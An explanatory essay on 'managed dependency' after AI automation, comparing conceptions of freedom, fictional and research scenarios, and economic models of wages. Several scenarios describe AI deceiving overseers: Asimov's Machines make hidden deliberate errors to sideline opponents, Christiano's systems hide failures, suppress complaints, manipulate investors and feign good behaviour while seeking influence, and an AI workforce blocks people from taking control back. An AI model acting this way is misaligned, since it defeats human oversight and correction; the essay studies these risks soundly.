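# Human freedom after automation: managed dependency, gradual loss of autonomy, and guaranteed income

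## What is managed dependency, and which freedoms does it threaten?

Managed dependency is an arrangement in which people get what they need from systems they do not run and cannot effectively change or leave. It belongs to a group of possible futures that share four features. Artificial intelligence (AI) runs the systems that require thinking, such as administration, finance and planning. Robots take over physical work, but more slowly. People live on an income floor, which means any guaranteed minimum income, whatever its conditions or source. Finally, people can decide fewer things, alone or together.

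Each part can occur without the others. Software could do most office work while roofers and nurses went on earning wages. Robots could replace factory workers in a country that paid its unemployed nothing. Many European countries already run minimum-income schemes while still relying on human workers. Choice has also often shrunk for reasons other than automation. In his early nineteenth-century lecture *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, Constant recalled a Spartan musician who could not add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates. So even if there is a good argument that machines will do the work, the claim that people will lose their freedom needs its own evidence.

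Almost everyone in a rich country depends on a power grid that somebody else runs, but a dissatisfied customer can switch supplier, install solar panels or vote for a different regulator. Managed dependency begins when such remedies no longer work, even if they formally exist. A legal right to leave a system is of little use when no other system will feed the person who leaves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) compares people in the extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". The comparison is harsh, since these people might also have votes, savings and pleasant lives. Whether they would be free depends on how freedom is defined, and political philosophers have defined it in several ways.

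### Five kinds of freedom

The narrowest of these freedoms is non-interference. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) took a person to be free to the degree that no other human being interferes with what he does. Inability alone does not make someone unfree, so a man who cannot jump ten feet in the air is not a victim of coercion. Someone too poor to buy a loaf is as unable to have it as if the law forbade it, but Berlin thought she would call this a loss of freedom only if she believed that other people's arrangements kept her poor, and that belief about causes may be false.

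Software can cut off a person's income without anyone handling her case. But someone bought the software and approved the rule, and Berlin counted the part that people play indirectly and unintentionally. Automated interference is therefore still interference, as long as it can be traced to human arrangements. In 1958, Berlin had no reason to ask how far back it can be traced when systems are designed by other systems.

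Berlin also saw that this sort of freedom can exist without self-government. A liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a wide area in which to do as they please, and "Who governs me?" is logically a different question from "How far does government interfere with me?" An automated state with light rules would do well on the latter question however little say its citizens had. (It would do badly if it closed every door but one, however attractive the room behind it.)

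Real freedom requires the means, as well as the legal right, to do what one might want to do. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs based his case for a universal basic income (UBI) on this idea. A UBI is an income floor paid regularly in cash to everyone, with no work requirement or means test. *Justifying Basic Income?* (Gough, 1996) sets out Van Parijs's conditions for a free society: a well-enforced structure of rights, ownership by each person of herself, and the greatest possible opportunity for each person to do whatever she might want to do. The third condition separates real freedom from merely formal freedom. A woman who has the right to travel but cannot afford the fare has only the formal freedom to travel, whether or not anyone is to blame for her lack of money.

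Van Parijs and Vanderborght, in *Basic income*, favour cash over food or housing because cash leaves people free to follow their own preferences. Their definition does not require a basic income to be enough to live on. Current proposals for a partial basic income often fall below the official poverty threshold, and the book's Belgian and French examples are about 600 and 500 euros a month, respectively. A country could therefore have a basic income while many of its citizens had rather little real freedom.

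Non-domination means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power to interfere, even if nobody ever uses that power. Philip Pettit, the philosopher most closely associated with the idea today, would disagree with Berlin about the despot. In Pettit's view, a slave with a kindly master who never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. To judge whether people are free in this sense, we therefore have to find out what would stop a system from treating them worse, because observing how well it treats them isn't enough.

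Personal autonomy concerns forming one's own judgments and acting on one's own values. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called the autonomous person "part author of his own life". *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* (Burra, 2016) lists Raz's conditions for autonomy: certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagined two people who lack autonomy. The Man in the Pit can choose only among trivial things, and the Hounded Woman can think only about staying alive. A comfortable dependant is closer to the Man in the Pit, because she has many choices but few important ones.

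Raz also held that some options exist only if society supplies them. Someone can design buildings regularly without being an architect, because an architect has a recognised place among clients and institutions. If machines did all the designing, people could still draw houses, but the profession might no longer exist. Manipulation can also invade a person's autonomy without removing any options, so we cannot detect it by counting options.

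In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall describes a person who gets whatever she would have chosen, and gets it because she would have chosen it, but has no control over whether she gets it. This is close to how a well-behaved AI provider might treat people. Wall counts the lack of control as a real deficiency. Berlin had warned of something worse, a "monstrous impersonation" in which a ruler works out what people would choose if they were wiser and then treats that as what they did choose.

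Collective self-government is the ability of a population to change the rules and institutions it lives under. Constant argued that for citizens of ancient republics, liberty meant exercising sovereignty together, by voting on laws and holding magistrates to account, and that they accepted close control of their private lives along with it. Modern citizens have independent private lives, but their sovereignty is almost always suspended. Constant thought this was unavoidable, partly because modern citizens lack the leisure that slavery gave the ancients. Without slaves, 20,000 Athenians could not have spent every day in the public square. Robots might provide that leisure, but they would not remove his other reason, which was that individuals in a large state can hardly perceive any influence of their own.

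These thinkers also disagree about whether a loss of freedom requires someone to be responsible for it, which matters because managed dependency may come about without anyone intending it. Berlin thought that some human involvement was required. Raz, on Burra's reading, held that intentional interference always invades autonomy, while natural conditions that leave a person the same choices need not. Wall thinks the difference is smaller than people usually suppose, since a man who falls into a pit through bad luck cannot lead his life on his own terms either. Wall's position seems the better guide for judging managed dependency, because the people living under it would lack the same options whether or not anyone had taken them away.

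### One income from three sources

Suppose Marta has 2,000 euros a month after tax and pays the same rent in three versions of her life. In the first, she earns the money in a warehouse. In the second, the constitution grants the sum to every resident, the courts enforce it, and only a large parliamentary majority can change it. In the third, an automated agency pays her, reviews her file each month, and can stop the payments without giving reasons.

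These lives hardly differ by the standard of non-interference. The warehouse worker must follow the foreman's instructions, which she accepted with the job, but otherwise nobody forbids her anything the others may do. The agency does not interfere as long as it never stops a payment.

The wage gives Marta less real freedom than either payment does, because the warehouse takes forty hours of her week and the payments take none. The two payments also give her different amounts of real freedom once she plans beyond next month. She can sign a long lease or begin a four-year course on the constitutional payment, but doing either on the agency's money would be rash, and a careful landlord might refuse her.

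The agency comes out worst on non-domination. It may never have cut anyone off, but its unchecked power over Marta gives her a reason to avoid displeasing it, perhaps by skipping the demonstration or wording a complaint very politely. Human officials can hold the same power. *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025) recounts that some republican theorists have argued for a UBI because administrative bureaucracies threaten non-domination. The warehouse owner also has power over Marta, and how much depends on the law of dismissal and on what other jobs she could get. Under the constitutional payment, no single official can cut her off.

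Her personal autonomy varies less neatly. Raz used the term "personal needs" for whatever a person must have to continue the life she has embarked on, and he held that a life dictated by such needs is not autonomous. Marta's flat and her course are needs of this kind, so she may shape her choices to satisfy an agency that can take them away, even if nobody threatens her. The warehouse job could exhaust her, or it could be one stage in a working life she is making for herself. The constitutional payment protects her independence but cannot guarantee that she will have worthwhile options.

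The ranking changes for collective self-government, because the Marta who works can strike. The firm would lose her labor and the state would lose the tax on her wages. The Marta with the constitutional payment can vote and go to court, but nobody needs her work. Kulveit and colleagues describe how, when a whole population is in her position, a government that once relied on its citizens for revenue comes to provide their income, which gives it economic leverage over them. Her payment is then only as secure as the institutions that enforce it, and she has lost one of the ways people have made such institutions keep their promises. All three Martas have the same household income, so income statistics alone cannot distinguish them.

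### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of lost influence. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose influence. The labour share, the part of national income that people earn from work, falls towards zero, but people still gain from growth through redistribution, a UBI or ownership stakes (legal shares in productive assets). Elections continue, and public services may well improve, with less crime and petty corruption, as politicians come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. The paper compares this to the present situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states.

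Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs, although the economy around them is rich. AI systems might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Or producers might stop making resource-intensive goods for humans once people account for too small a share of spending to be worth serving.

Managed dependency, with its income floor, looks like relative disempowerment, but the relative and absolute kinds are closer than they seem. Kulveit and colleagues class their farm animals as absolutely disempowered even though the animals have food and shelter. This makes sense if to "secure" basic needs means more than to have them met, because cattle can do nothing to ensure that they will still be fed tomorrow. A well-paid population with no leverage over its provider would be in the same position, so it could go from relative to absolute disempowerment through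 a change it had no part in.

Managed dependency is easy to confuse with other bad futures. In the usual story of an AI takeover, systems with aims of their own suddenly turn on people, perhaps after a period of deception. Managed dependency can arise even if every machine does what its operator asks. In a coup, an identifiable group seizes power. The winners might then create managed dependency by using an income floor to keep everyone else quiet, but lawful purchases and popular policies could also produce it. It can also arise through gradual disempowerment, in which no one seizes power and human influence over the economy, the state and culture declines as AI replaces people in many small steps. Managed dependency also differs from mass poverty, which the income floor exists to prevent, so poverty statistics would not reveal it.

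### Revocable and irrevocable delegation

People hand over decisions all the time, and doing so often makes them freer. When a shopkeeper hires an accountant, the delegation is revocable because he can inspect the books, dismiss her, and find another accountant or do the sums himself. To take the decision back, he has to understand roughly what she has been doing, someone else has to be able to do it, and he has to be able to bear the cost of the change. If any of these conditions fails, the delegation becomes irrevocable, even if he still has a contractual right to end it.

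With AI, they might lapse together. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to rivals that do not, so taking decisions back from AI would ruin any firm that did it alone. They also expect that people will need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they already need lawyers to deal with the legal system. People's skills could also weaken. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation, as the foundation of autonomy. It reports the concern that worse decision-making skills could leave people unable to oversee AI in critical sectors. Bengio and colleagues call such society-wide effects highly speculative and add that researchers lack the methods to detect them.

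Wall uses John Stuart Mill's remarks on polygamous marriage among the Mormons to consider whether an irrevocable handover matters if people freely agreed to it. Mill believed that the women entered these marriages freely, but he still described the result as chains. One could say that a life is autonomous if the person autonomously chose it, even if she chose to stop making choices, or that she has to go on making her own decisions. Wall adopts the second, ongoing conception, arguing that giving up future autonomy is a loss to the person and that an account of her well-being should include it. This conception still allows binding commitments, which are among the main ways people direct their own lives. A marriage between equals, for example, also closes off options but leaves both partners with enough of them.

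A society that delegates irrevocably also binds people who are not yet born. One generation might vote, freely and with good information, to hand the running of its economy to machines permanently. Its children would live under the arrangement without having chosen it, so their lives would fail even the more permissive test, which requires only a single free choice.

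## Which versions of this future have been described?

Writers were describing managed dependency long before anyone built a computer. Their accounts differ most in how people become dependent. In some, a well-meaning power takes over running people's lives. In others, most people's work is no longer needed, and whoever owns the machines must decide where to put them. The more recent accounts often involve no such decision, and people lose control through purchases and reforms that each seemed sensible at the time. Other accounts of life without work are cheerful, and a few of them describe much the same institutions as the grim ones.

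### Benevolent care

The oldest version, in Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*, does not involve machines. Tocqueville predicted in 1840 that democratic nations had more to fear from guardians than from tyrants. He imagined an "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" government that would supply people's necessities, arrange their pleasures, direct their industry and regulate inheritance, like a parent who does not want the children to grow up. It would seldom force anyone to do anything, but its small, complicated rules would keep people from acting until they lost the habit of deciding for themselves.

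In Tocqueville's account, elections would continue, and citizens would leave their dependence "just long enough to select their master" and then return to it. He much preferred this to rule by someone nobody had elected, but he doubted that people who had given up governing themselves in small matters could choose well in large ones. He called such a constitution a "short-lived monster" and expected it to give way to freer institutions or to a single master.

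Tocqueville also thought that no Roman emperor could have run such a system, partly because the emperors lacked the information and administrative machinery to direct each subject's life. AI would plainly weaken those limits. The citizens he describes still work, and a strike would affect their government, but they have lost the inclination to organise one. In his account, then, people lose their personal autonomy while the economy still needs them.

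*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) puts a machine in the guardian's place. People live alone in identical underground rooms, where buttons summon food, clothing, music, hot baths and literature. Vashti, who lectures to an audience she never meets, is content, except that she wants a smaller bed and can't have one because beds are the same size all over the world. Her son Kuno wants to see the surface of the earth. The law allows this with a permit and a respirator, but he finds his own way out. The Central Committee threatens him with Homelessness, which means exposure to the outer air and, as far as anyone knows, death. Some years later the Committee abolishes respirators, and hardly anyone objects, because advanced thinkers had long considered trips to the surface pointless.

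Forster's people cannot take back control of their affairs as the shopkeeper could take his books back from his accountant, because each worker knows only his own duties and nobody in the world understands the Machine as a whole. When the music develops a fault, Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint to a Central Committee that accepts no personal complaints. People get used to the faulty music, and then to bath water that stinks. Finally the beds fail to appear, the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair, and the system collapses, killing Vashti, Kuno and everyone around them. No despot is to blame, and the narrator insists that the Committee only announced the changes and did not cause them.

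In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots take away people's freedom without ever malfunctioning. They are instructed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they guard people so strictly that they forbid any activity with a risk in it. They operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor cannot change the instruction because he built them so that nobody could. The main character ends the story pretending to be happy, with nothing left to do.

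Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950) describes a much gentler version of this future. Four computers, called the Machines, plan the world economy, while people keep their jobs and offices. When small errors appear in production, the robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the Machines are making them deliberately to ease their opponents out of influential posts, and hiding this to protect people's pride. She is delighted that the Machines are in control. Few people in this world have lost any option they would notice, so the loss is almost entirely one of collective self-government. Nobody can check whether the Machines are right about what is good for humanity.

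*Life 3.0* (2017), physicist Max Tegmark's survey of possible futures with advanced AI, describes both a kind and an unkind AI guardian. In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, an AI openly runs the world by strict rules, people choose among regions with different ways of life, and most of them approve. In the "zookeeper" scenario, an AI keeps some people alive, and they feel like zoo animals. People are far more comfortable in the first scenario, but they could not replace the AI in either one.

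### Provision for people no longer needed

In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), engineers and managers run automated factories. People whose test scores keep them out of that class can join the army or a public works corps. They have homes and appliances, but nothing to do that matters to anyone. A group of rebels starts a riot in which people smash the machines. The revolt fails, and people soon start cheerfully repairing the machines.

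Marshall Brain, in *Manna* (2003), took the idea much further. Jacob Lewis, a teacher turned administrator, loses his job on a Friday afternoon. Manna, the management software that dismisses him, already knows that he cannot pay his next rent and that nobody will take him in, so two robots walk him straight to a bus. It takes him to a "terrafoam" dormitory, a windowless brown cube for people without work. Each cube was built for 76,800 residents, in rooms five feet by ten with a bed and a television, and when Jacob arrives the operators are adding bunks to double the number. The government used to send welfare cheques, but it decided that giving recipients choices was a bad idea and an expensive one. (Those choices are the reason Van Parijs and Vanderborght prefer cash.)

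The food is acceptable and the robots are polite. Residents may walk where they like until they approach an invisible edge, where robots turn them back, saying it is for their safety and citing a rabid dog or a possible thunderstorm. Anyone who keeps going gets an injection and wakes up in his room. A resident can leave once he has a means of support, but only Manna could give him one. The rich decide who gets on the ballot, and the police use cameras, microphones and phone taps to find and jail anyone who even discusses a protest.

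Jacob gets out because his father bought him two shares in 4GC, a company in Brain's second society. 4GC sold a billion shares at $1,000 each and used the trillion dollars to buy land in Australia, mines, factories and robots. Each shareholder receives 1,000 credits a week without working, and most housing costs between 100 and 500 credits. One of the society's nine principles is that nothing is owned, which is odd given that people hold shares in it. The dormitory robots let Jacob go because there will be one less person to feed.

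The Australian society watches its members even more closely than the American one does, logging every walk to the park. Robot referees follow what residents see, hear and do through an implant that replaces three vertebrae in the neck. If a referee predicts that someone will hit another person with a bat, it disconnects his brain from his muscles and takes over his body. The main political differences between Brain's two societies are that the Australian residents write the rules the referees enforce and share ownership equally. When Jacob asks what would stop somebody from turning them all into zombies, his guide, who admits that she is no engineer, tells him that the implant has a strict moral code and never blindly executes a program. The residents govern themselves collectively for as long as the system obeys them, but they have only her assurance that it can't be used to dominate them,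 and no defence if she is wrong.

*Manna* is partly advocacy. A review for Basic Income News (2014) describes Brain as a long-time supporter of basic income and the book as a thought experiment in favour of it. But the book makes a better argument for ownership than for a payment, because its happy residents hold shares, while its unhappy ones depend on a government that once paid them in cash and then changed its mind.

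Vonnegut and Brain both assume a rich country that looks after its own unemployed. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) considers the Global South, where that assumption is least safe. In its worst case, artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can) ends the need for large human populations. Colonial powers wanted the labour and resources of the regions they exploited, but the owners of AGI might want neither. Nobody would be given even dormitory housing, and informal economies would carry on, increasingly cut off from the credit, insurance and logistics that AI systems run.

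### Drift

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the best-known account in which nobody chooses the outcome. It begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, from goals that are not, such as preventing crime. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it will serve the measurable goal much better than the real one. In this scenario, automated policing eventually makes citizens feel safe by hiding its failures and suppressing their complaints.

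For a while people notice such problems and improve the measures. As the systems grow more complex, people can no longer work out how to do this, so they hand the task to machines that also optimize for something measurable. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because they are in fact getting richer, and a state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Owning shares gives people little protection either. Christiano's investors own parts of increasingly profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has had an effect, and Brain's shareholders could be in the same position without knowing it.

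In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people could not reverse course after delegating the world's work to about 100 billion AI employees. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workforce could stop them from trying. His 2019 post also describes a more violent ending, in which some AI systems seek influence and behave well only while doing so gains them more. A war or natural disaster could then set off many failures at once. People could also lose control quietly, for example when a general gives an order and nobody carries it out.

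Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, described a slower loss in *Human Compatible* (2019). Every generation has had to learn from the last how to run its civilisation, or the civilisation would have stopped. If machines can run it, people lose the main reason to learn. Russell calls the result enfeeblement and cites Forster's story as an early picture of it. People could become unable to do without the machines even if the machines obeyed them perfectly.

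Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) comes closest to the order of events in managed dependency, because AI takes over mental work years before robots take over physical work. By the late 2020s, office workers in rich countries spend a few hours a day attending a morning meeting, checking on the AIs and approving decisions that the law requires a human to approve. Mass layoffs are rarer than one might expect, because firms are profitable and fear a backlash, but firms stop hiring, so young people lose the most. Poorer countries lose their exports of office services. The European Union makes human involvement compulsory in many corporate and government tasks, and defenders of a similar American bill admit that such jobs would be a disguised basic income. In the early 2030s, Americans still think a real universal basic income is too expensive, even though the economy is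 growing by 5 per cent a year.

Robots arrive later, with OpenAI's humanoids reaching a rate of a million a year in late 2031 and total robot capacity roughly quadrupling annually. At the end, a thousand people give instructions to a thousand AIs, which obey, but which results survive depends on competition, so human wishes influence the outcome without determining it. China's ruling party promises that at least a billion Han Chinese will always exist. Laine has argued elsewhere that powerful actors lose their reason to invest in people they do not need, which he calls "the intelligence curse". When a reader suggested that altruistic people in key AI posts had prevented the worst in this story, Laine replied that the self-image of the political elites mattered far more, because American leaders think of themselves as lovers of freedom and Chinese leaders as guardians of a civilisation. He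 compared this to eighteenth-century Britain, where opposition to slavery grew partly because Britons thought of themselves as a free people. On this account, people live well because it suits their rulers' self-image, so they do not have non-domination.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future that begins with similar steps and ends with nearly everyone dead, although nobody intends it. Robots become friends and helpers, and some jurisdictions grant them rights. AI advisers do so well that politicians nearly promise to approve whatever they recommend, and later some countries let AI systems stand for office. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons, donating their wages to charity and paying small dividends to their creators and supporters. They soon outnumber people as consumers and then as voters. Solar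 panels become more profitable than crops, and most of the remaining people starve. This is absolute disempowerment, and the scenario includes no income floor.

In another possible outcome, people are left alone. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models a dual economy in which people keep working with the physical capital they own, while a self-contained AI economy grows rapidly beside them and takes all the gains from faster growth. Inequality among people might fall. They would not depend on anyone's payments, but they would own a shrinking share of the world and could be unable to stop the AI economy from taking the land. Kulveit and colleagues explain in general terms how human influence could decline in ways like these.

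### Life without work as a good outcome

John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that paid work is bad enough for most people that they should welcome its end. He worries more about the rest of life, because people could become spectators if machines also make discoveries and decisions. His preferred solution is a "virtual utopia", where people pursue skill and excellence in games and other activities whose stakes they set for themselves. The last chapter of *Manna* describes something similar. Jacob's old roommate spends almost his whole life in virtual worlds while the implant feeds, washes and exercises his body, and Jacob grows food and makes clay pots in a village modelled on colonial Williamsburg.

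In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers what people would have left to do if technology could do everything, including what they now do in their leisure time. A person might have no practical reason to exercise, for example, if a drug had the same effect. Bostrom thinks that pleasure, rich experience and invented or inherited purposes could still make such lives good. But he sets the discussion in a "solved world", where both technology and politics are in good order, so his characters don't have to consider who could cut off the goods and services they depend on.

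*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an economy that no longer pursues growth, in which AI helps work out what people need and how to provide it with the fewest resources. Universal public services supply it, and citizens choose among the options by deliberation and direct democracy. Brain's dormitories also provide services in place of cash, so citizens' freedom in this scheme depends on their votes. Unless they could overrule the AI's view of what they need, the scheme would come close to what Berlin feared, a ruler who decides what people would want if they were wiser.

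Consent matters to happiness as well as to freedom. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) finds that people who leave work voluntarily may fare much better than people who are forced out, even when their material circumstances are the same. The finding fits both halves of Brain's book, since his shareholders choose their new life and his dormitory residents do not. It is harder to apply to a whole society. People who retire today could usually have kept working, but under full automation there might be no jobs to turn down, and it is unclear whether anyone's leisure would then count as chosen.

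### The scenarios side by side

| Scenario | Who controls production | What people receive | Freedoms lost | Can anyone leave? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tocqueville | Private citizens under close state direction | Security and small pleasures | Personal autonomy, then self-government | Voters can change the guardian but stay under guardianship | Freer institutions or a single master |
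| Forster | A Machine that nobody fully understands | Everything, at the press of a button | All five | With a permit and respirator, until the Committee abolishes respirators | Collapse and mass death |
| Williamson | Robots that nobody can reprogram | Total service and safety | All five | No | Permanent care |
| Asimov | Four planning computers | Jobs and prosperity | Self-government, non-domination | No | The Machines stay in charge |
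| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | One AI | Comfort in a region of their choice | Self-government, non-domination | Only to another region | It lasts as long as the AI wishes |
| Vonnegut | Engineers and managers | Goods, plus army service or public works | Self-government, worthwhile options | Only upwards, by test score | A failed revolt |
| Brain, dormitories | A rich minority | A bed, meals and television | All five | With a job, or a share bought earlier | Jacob leaves and the system continues |
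| Brain, Australia | Shareholders, equally | 1,000 credits a week | Privacy, non-domination | Residents travel abroad | Contentment |
| *What failure looks like* | AI systems, behind nominal human owners | Growing wealth, for a time | Self-government, personal autonomy | States that slow down fall behind | A quiet loss of influence or a sudden breakdown |
| Russell | Machines acting for people | Every service | Personal autonomy, through lost skills | In principle, but few would know how | Dependence that is hard to reverse |
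| Laine | AI systems, with humans approving | Salaries for nominal jobs, perhaps a UBI later | Self-government, non-domination | Firms that keep humans in charge lose ground | Competition outweighs human wishes |
| Critch and Tsimerman | Robots with legal rights | Small dividends for a few | All five | No | Starvation |
| Danaher and Bostrom | Largely left open | Abundance and free time | None, if politics goes well | Largely left open | Good lives without work |

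In most of these stories, people keep formal authority after they lose real control. Tocqueville's citizens vote, Asimov's officials keep their offices and Laine's employees sign their approvals. People often keep the right to leave after losing the means, as Kuno and the dormitory residents do. They also adapt to their situation, as when Vashti comes to hear the fault in the music as part of the melody and Jacob's roommate learns not to think about a way out. If these patterns appeared in reality, a survey of people's satisfaction or a list of their legal rights would not reveal them.

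Some of these writers had read the others, however, so they did not arrive at these patterns independently. Many of the most frightening details are also choices the author made. Forster and Williamson give people only one provider, whereas people with competing providers could at least switch. Brain's rich need nothing from the poor and refuse to share with them, yet they keep paying for the dormitories. Critch and Tsimerman's story requires robots to get the vote and governments to let people starve. If only people could vote and the state bought them food, it would become a story of managed dependency. In Laine's scenario, researchers learn by 2027 how to train models that accept correction, and one reader remarked that this simply declared the problem solved. Another reader expected a robot economy to grow far faster than Laine's, which would remove the long interval between automated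 offices and automated factories.

The endings are the least trustworthy part of these accounts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents people's influence at a given time as a number between 0 and 1, and treats the chance of losing that influence permanently as a separate question. A society's influence could stay near zero for decades and then recover. Tocqueville expected the future he described to change before long and gave reasons, but Williamson's lasts forever because he made the robots impossible to reprogram.

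A scenario can be coherent without being likely. If it requires five independent events, each with a 70 per cent chance, the chance that all five happen is about 17 per cent, and every added detail lowers it. Christiano accepts this about his own post, writing that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. The chance that people lose control in some way can still be much higher than the chance of any single scenario, because there are many ways it could happen. Nearly all the scenarios that involve AI assume that machines will do most of the world's thinking, and eventually its physical work, better or more cheaply than people.

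## Will machines take over the work, and in what order?

Whether machines will do most of the world's work depends on prices as well as engineering. A machine that can do a job may cost more than the person who does it now, and someone whose job is half automated may earn more than before. Economists therefore often study tasks rather than whole jobs. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases late payers and explains the accounts to her boss. Software may enter the invoices for years before it can explain the accounts.

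### How automation can raise wages and then lower them

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do more of these tasks, and only people can do the rest. Production requires all the tasks, and doing more of one makes up poorly for doing too little of another, much as a builder with plenty of bricks still needs someone to lay them.

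When machines take over some tasks, people move to the others. The machines' tasks become cheap and plentiful, so the shortage of human work is what limits output. An extra worker then adds more to output than before, and wages rise. But as machines take over more tasks, people crowd into the few that are left, until there are more than enough workers for them. People then have to compete with machines for the same tasks, and their pay falls to what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

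The table below applies Korinek and Suh's formula with the values from their simulations. Output then equals A ÷ [m²/K + (1 − m)²/L], where m is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of machines and other capital (4.6), L is the supply of labour (1) and A is general productivity (0.5). The wage is what a little extra labour would add to output. The table sets output and wages at 100 for an economy without automation and holds the capital stock constant.

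| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 20% | 154 | 152 | 99% |
| 40% | 253 | 231 | 91% |
| 60% | 420 | 282 | 67% |
| 80% | 558 | 125 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 560 | 100 | 18% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 58 per cent of tasks. Korinek and Suh start their simulations at 61 per cent, because that gives workers about two thirds of national income. So on their numbers, further automation would already lower wages if nobody invested. Doubling the capital stock in the 80 per cent row would raise the wage from 125 to 333, because the extra machines would make human work scarce again. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 100 no matter how much capital there is.

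In the simulation where machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while growth eventually reaches 18 per cent a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. Another simulation has a burst of automation that leaves many difficult tasks unautomated, as might happen if AI quickly took over office work. Wages also collapse in that simulation, but they start to recover around the ninth year, when the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again.

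These dates are assumptions, which Korinek and Suh took from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 guess of 5 to 20 years. In their model, if a tenth of national income goes to the owners of a fixed resource such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is gradual. If machines also speed up research, wages can start growing again after a collapse.

### The price of replacing a person

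In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers what happens to pay once machines can do all economically valuable work. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not have to. Producing energy and moving goods are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and literature are probably supplementary. As computing power grows, machines take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. People may also keep some supplementary work to themselves, because automating it would waste computing power.

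Suppose computers could do an hour of a translator's work using computing power that rents for 20 euros. Employers would pay her at most 20 euros for that hour, but they would still hire her because that frees the computers for other work. In Restrepo's basic model, the rental price eventually stabilises, so her hourly pay stays near 20 euros even if the economy grows a thousandfold. Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero, even though she is still working.

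Machines could take a long time to take over the work. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a single human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion people have at least thousands of times as much computing power as all their machines, although in the very long run the machines might reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. The comparison is crude, because a computer doesn't need to imitate a whole brain to do bookkeeping.

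Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages because Restrepo's starting point is an economy with no computing power, like the first row of the table. A fall from 282 back to 100 would satisfy his theorem, but it would still hurt people with mortgages based on wages of 282. The argument weakens if land or energy is scarce, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it.

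### Automation that pays for itself

Some of the money for machines comes from workers' pension funds and bank deposits. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) work out when automation could continue without workers' savings. They treat AI as "artificial labour" that does a person's work but that people can own and buy more of, like any other machine. Automation reaches this "breakaway" point when savings out of the income from capital and artificial labour cover the full cost of maintaining the machines and automating further tasks.

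Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners 40. Workers save a tenth of their income and owners save three tenths, so workers save 6 and owners save 12. If continued automation costs 15, 3 must come from workers' savings. Some years later, workers earn 35, owners earn 60 and the cost has risen to 16. Owners now save 18, so they can pay for all of it themselves, even though output has fallen from 100 to 95. Edhan and Hellman show that this is possible in general, because automation can shift enough income to owners to make up for a loss of output. Automation can also go too fast, cutting wages, and therefore workers' savings, before owners can replace those savings with their own.

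Rapid automation can make workers richer or poorer, depending partly on how easily firms can replace people with AI. If capital earns a third of national income, the threshold is an elasticity of substitution of 3, meaning that firms change the ratio of AI to human labour by 3 per cent when the relative price changes by 1 per cent. Adding more AI reduces total labour income if the elasticity is above 3 and increases it if the elasticity is below 3.

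Jobs can also last longer than tasks. Edhan and Hellman assume that a job needs a person as long as it has at least one core task that machines cannot do. If a job has ten core tasks drawn at random, and machines can do 90 per cent of all tasks, there is a 65 per cent chance that the job still needs a person. At 99 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent. The remaining jobs could pay very well even as total labour income disappeared, so high pay for a few professionals would be weak evidence of how everyone else was doing.

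The model contains no estimates from real economies and no dates. It does show a second way workers could become unnecessary, because an economy might stop needing their savings before or after it stops needing their work.

### Why human work might last

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise forever if people always have harder tasks to move to and saving keeps up with automation. It is unclear whether there will always be harder tasks. The brain is a finite physical object, so there may be a limit to how difficult its tasks can be. Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do every task people can do.

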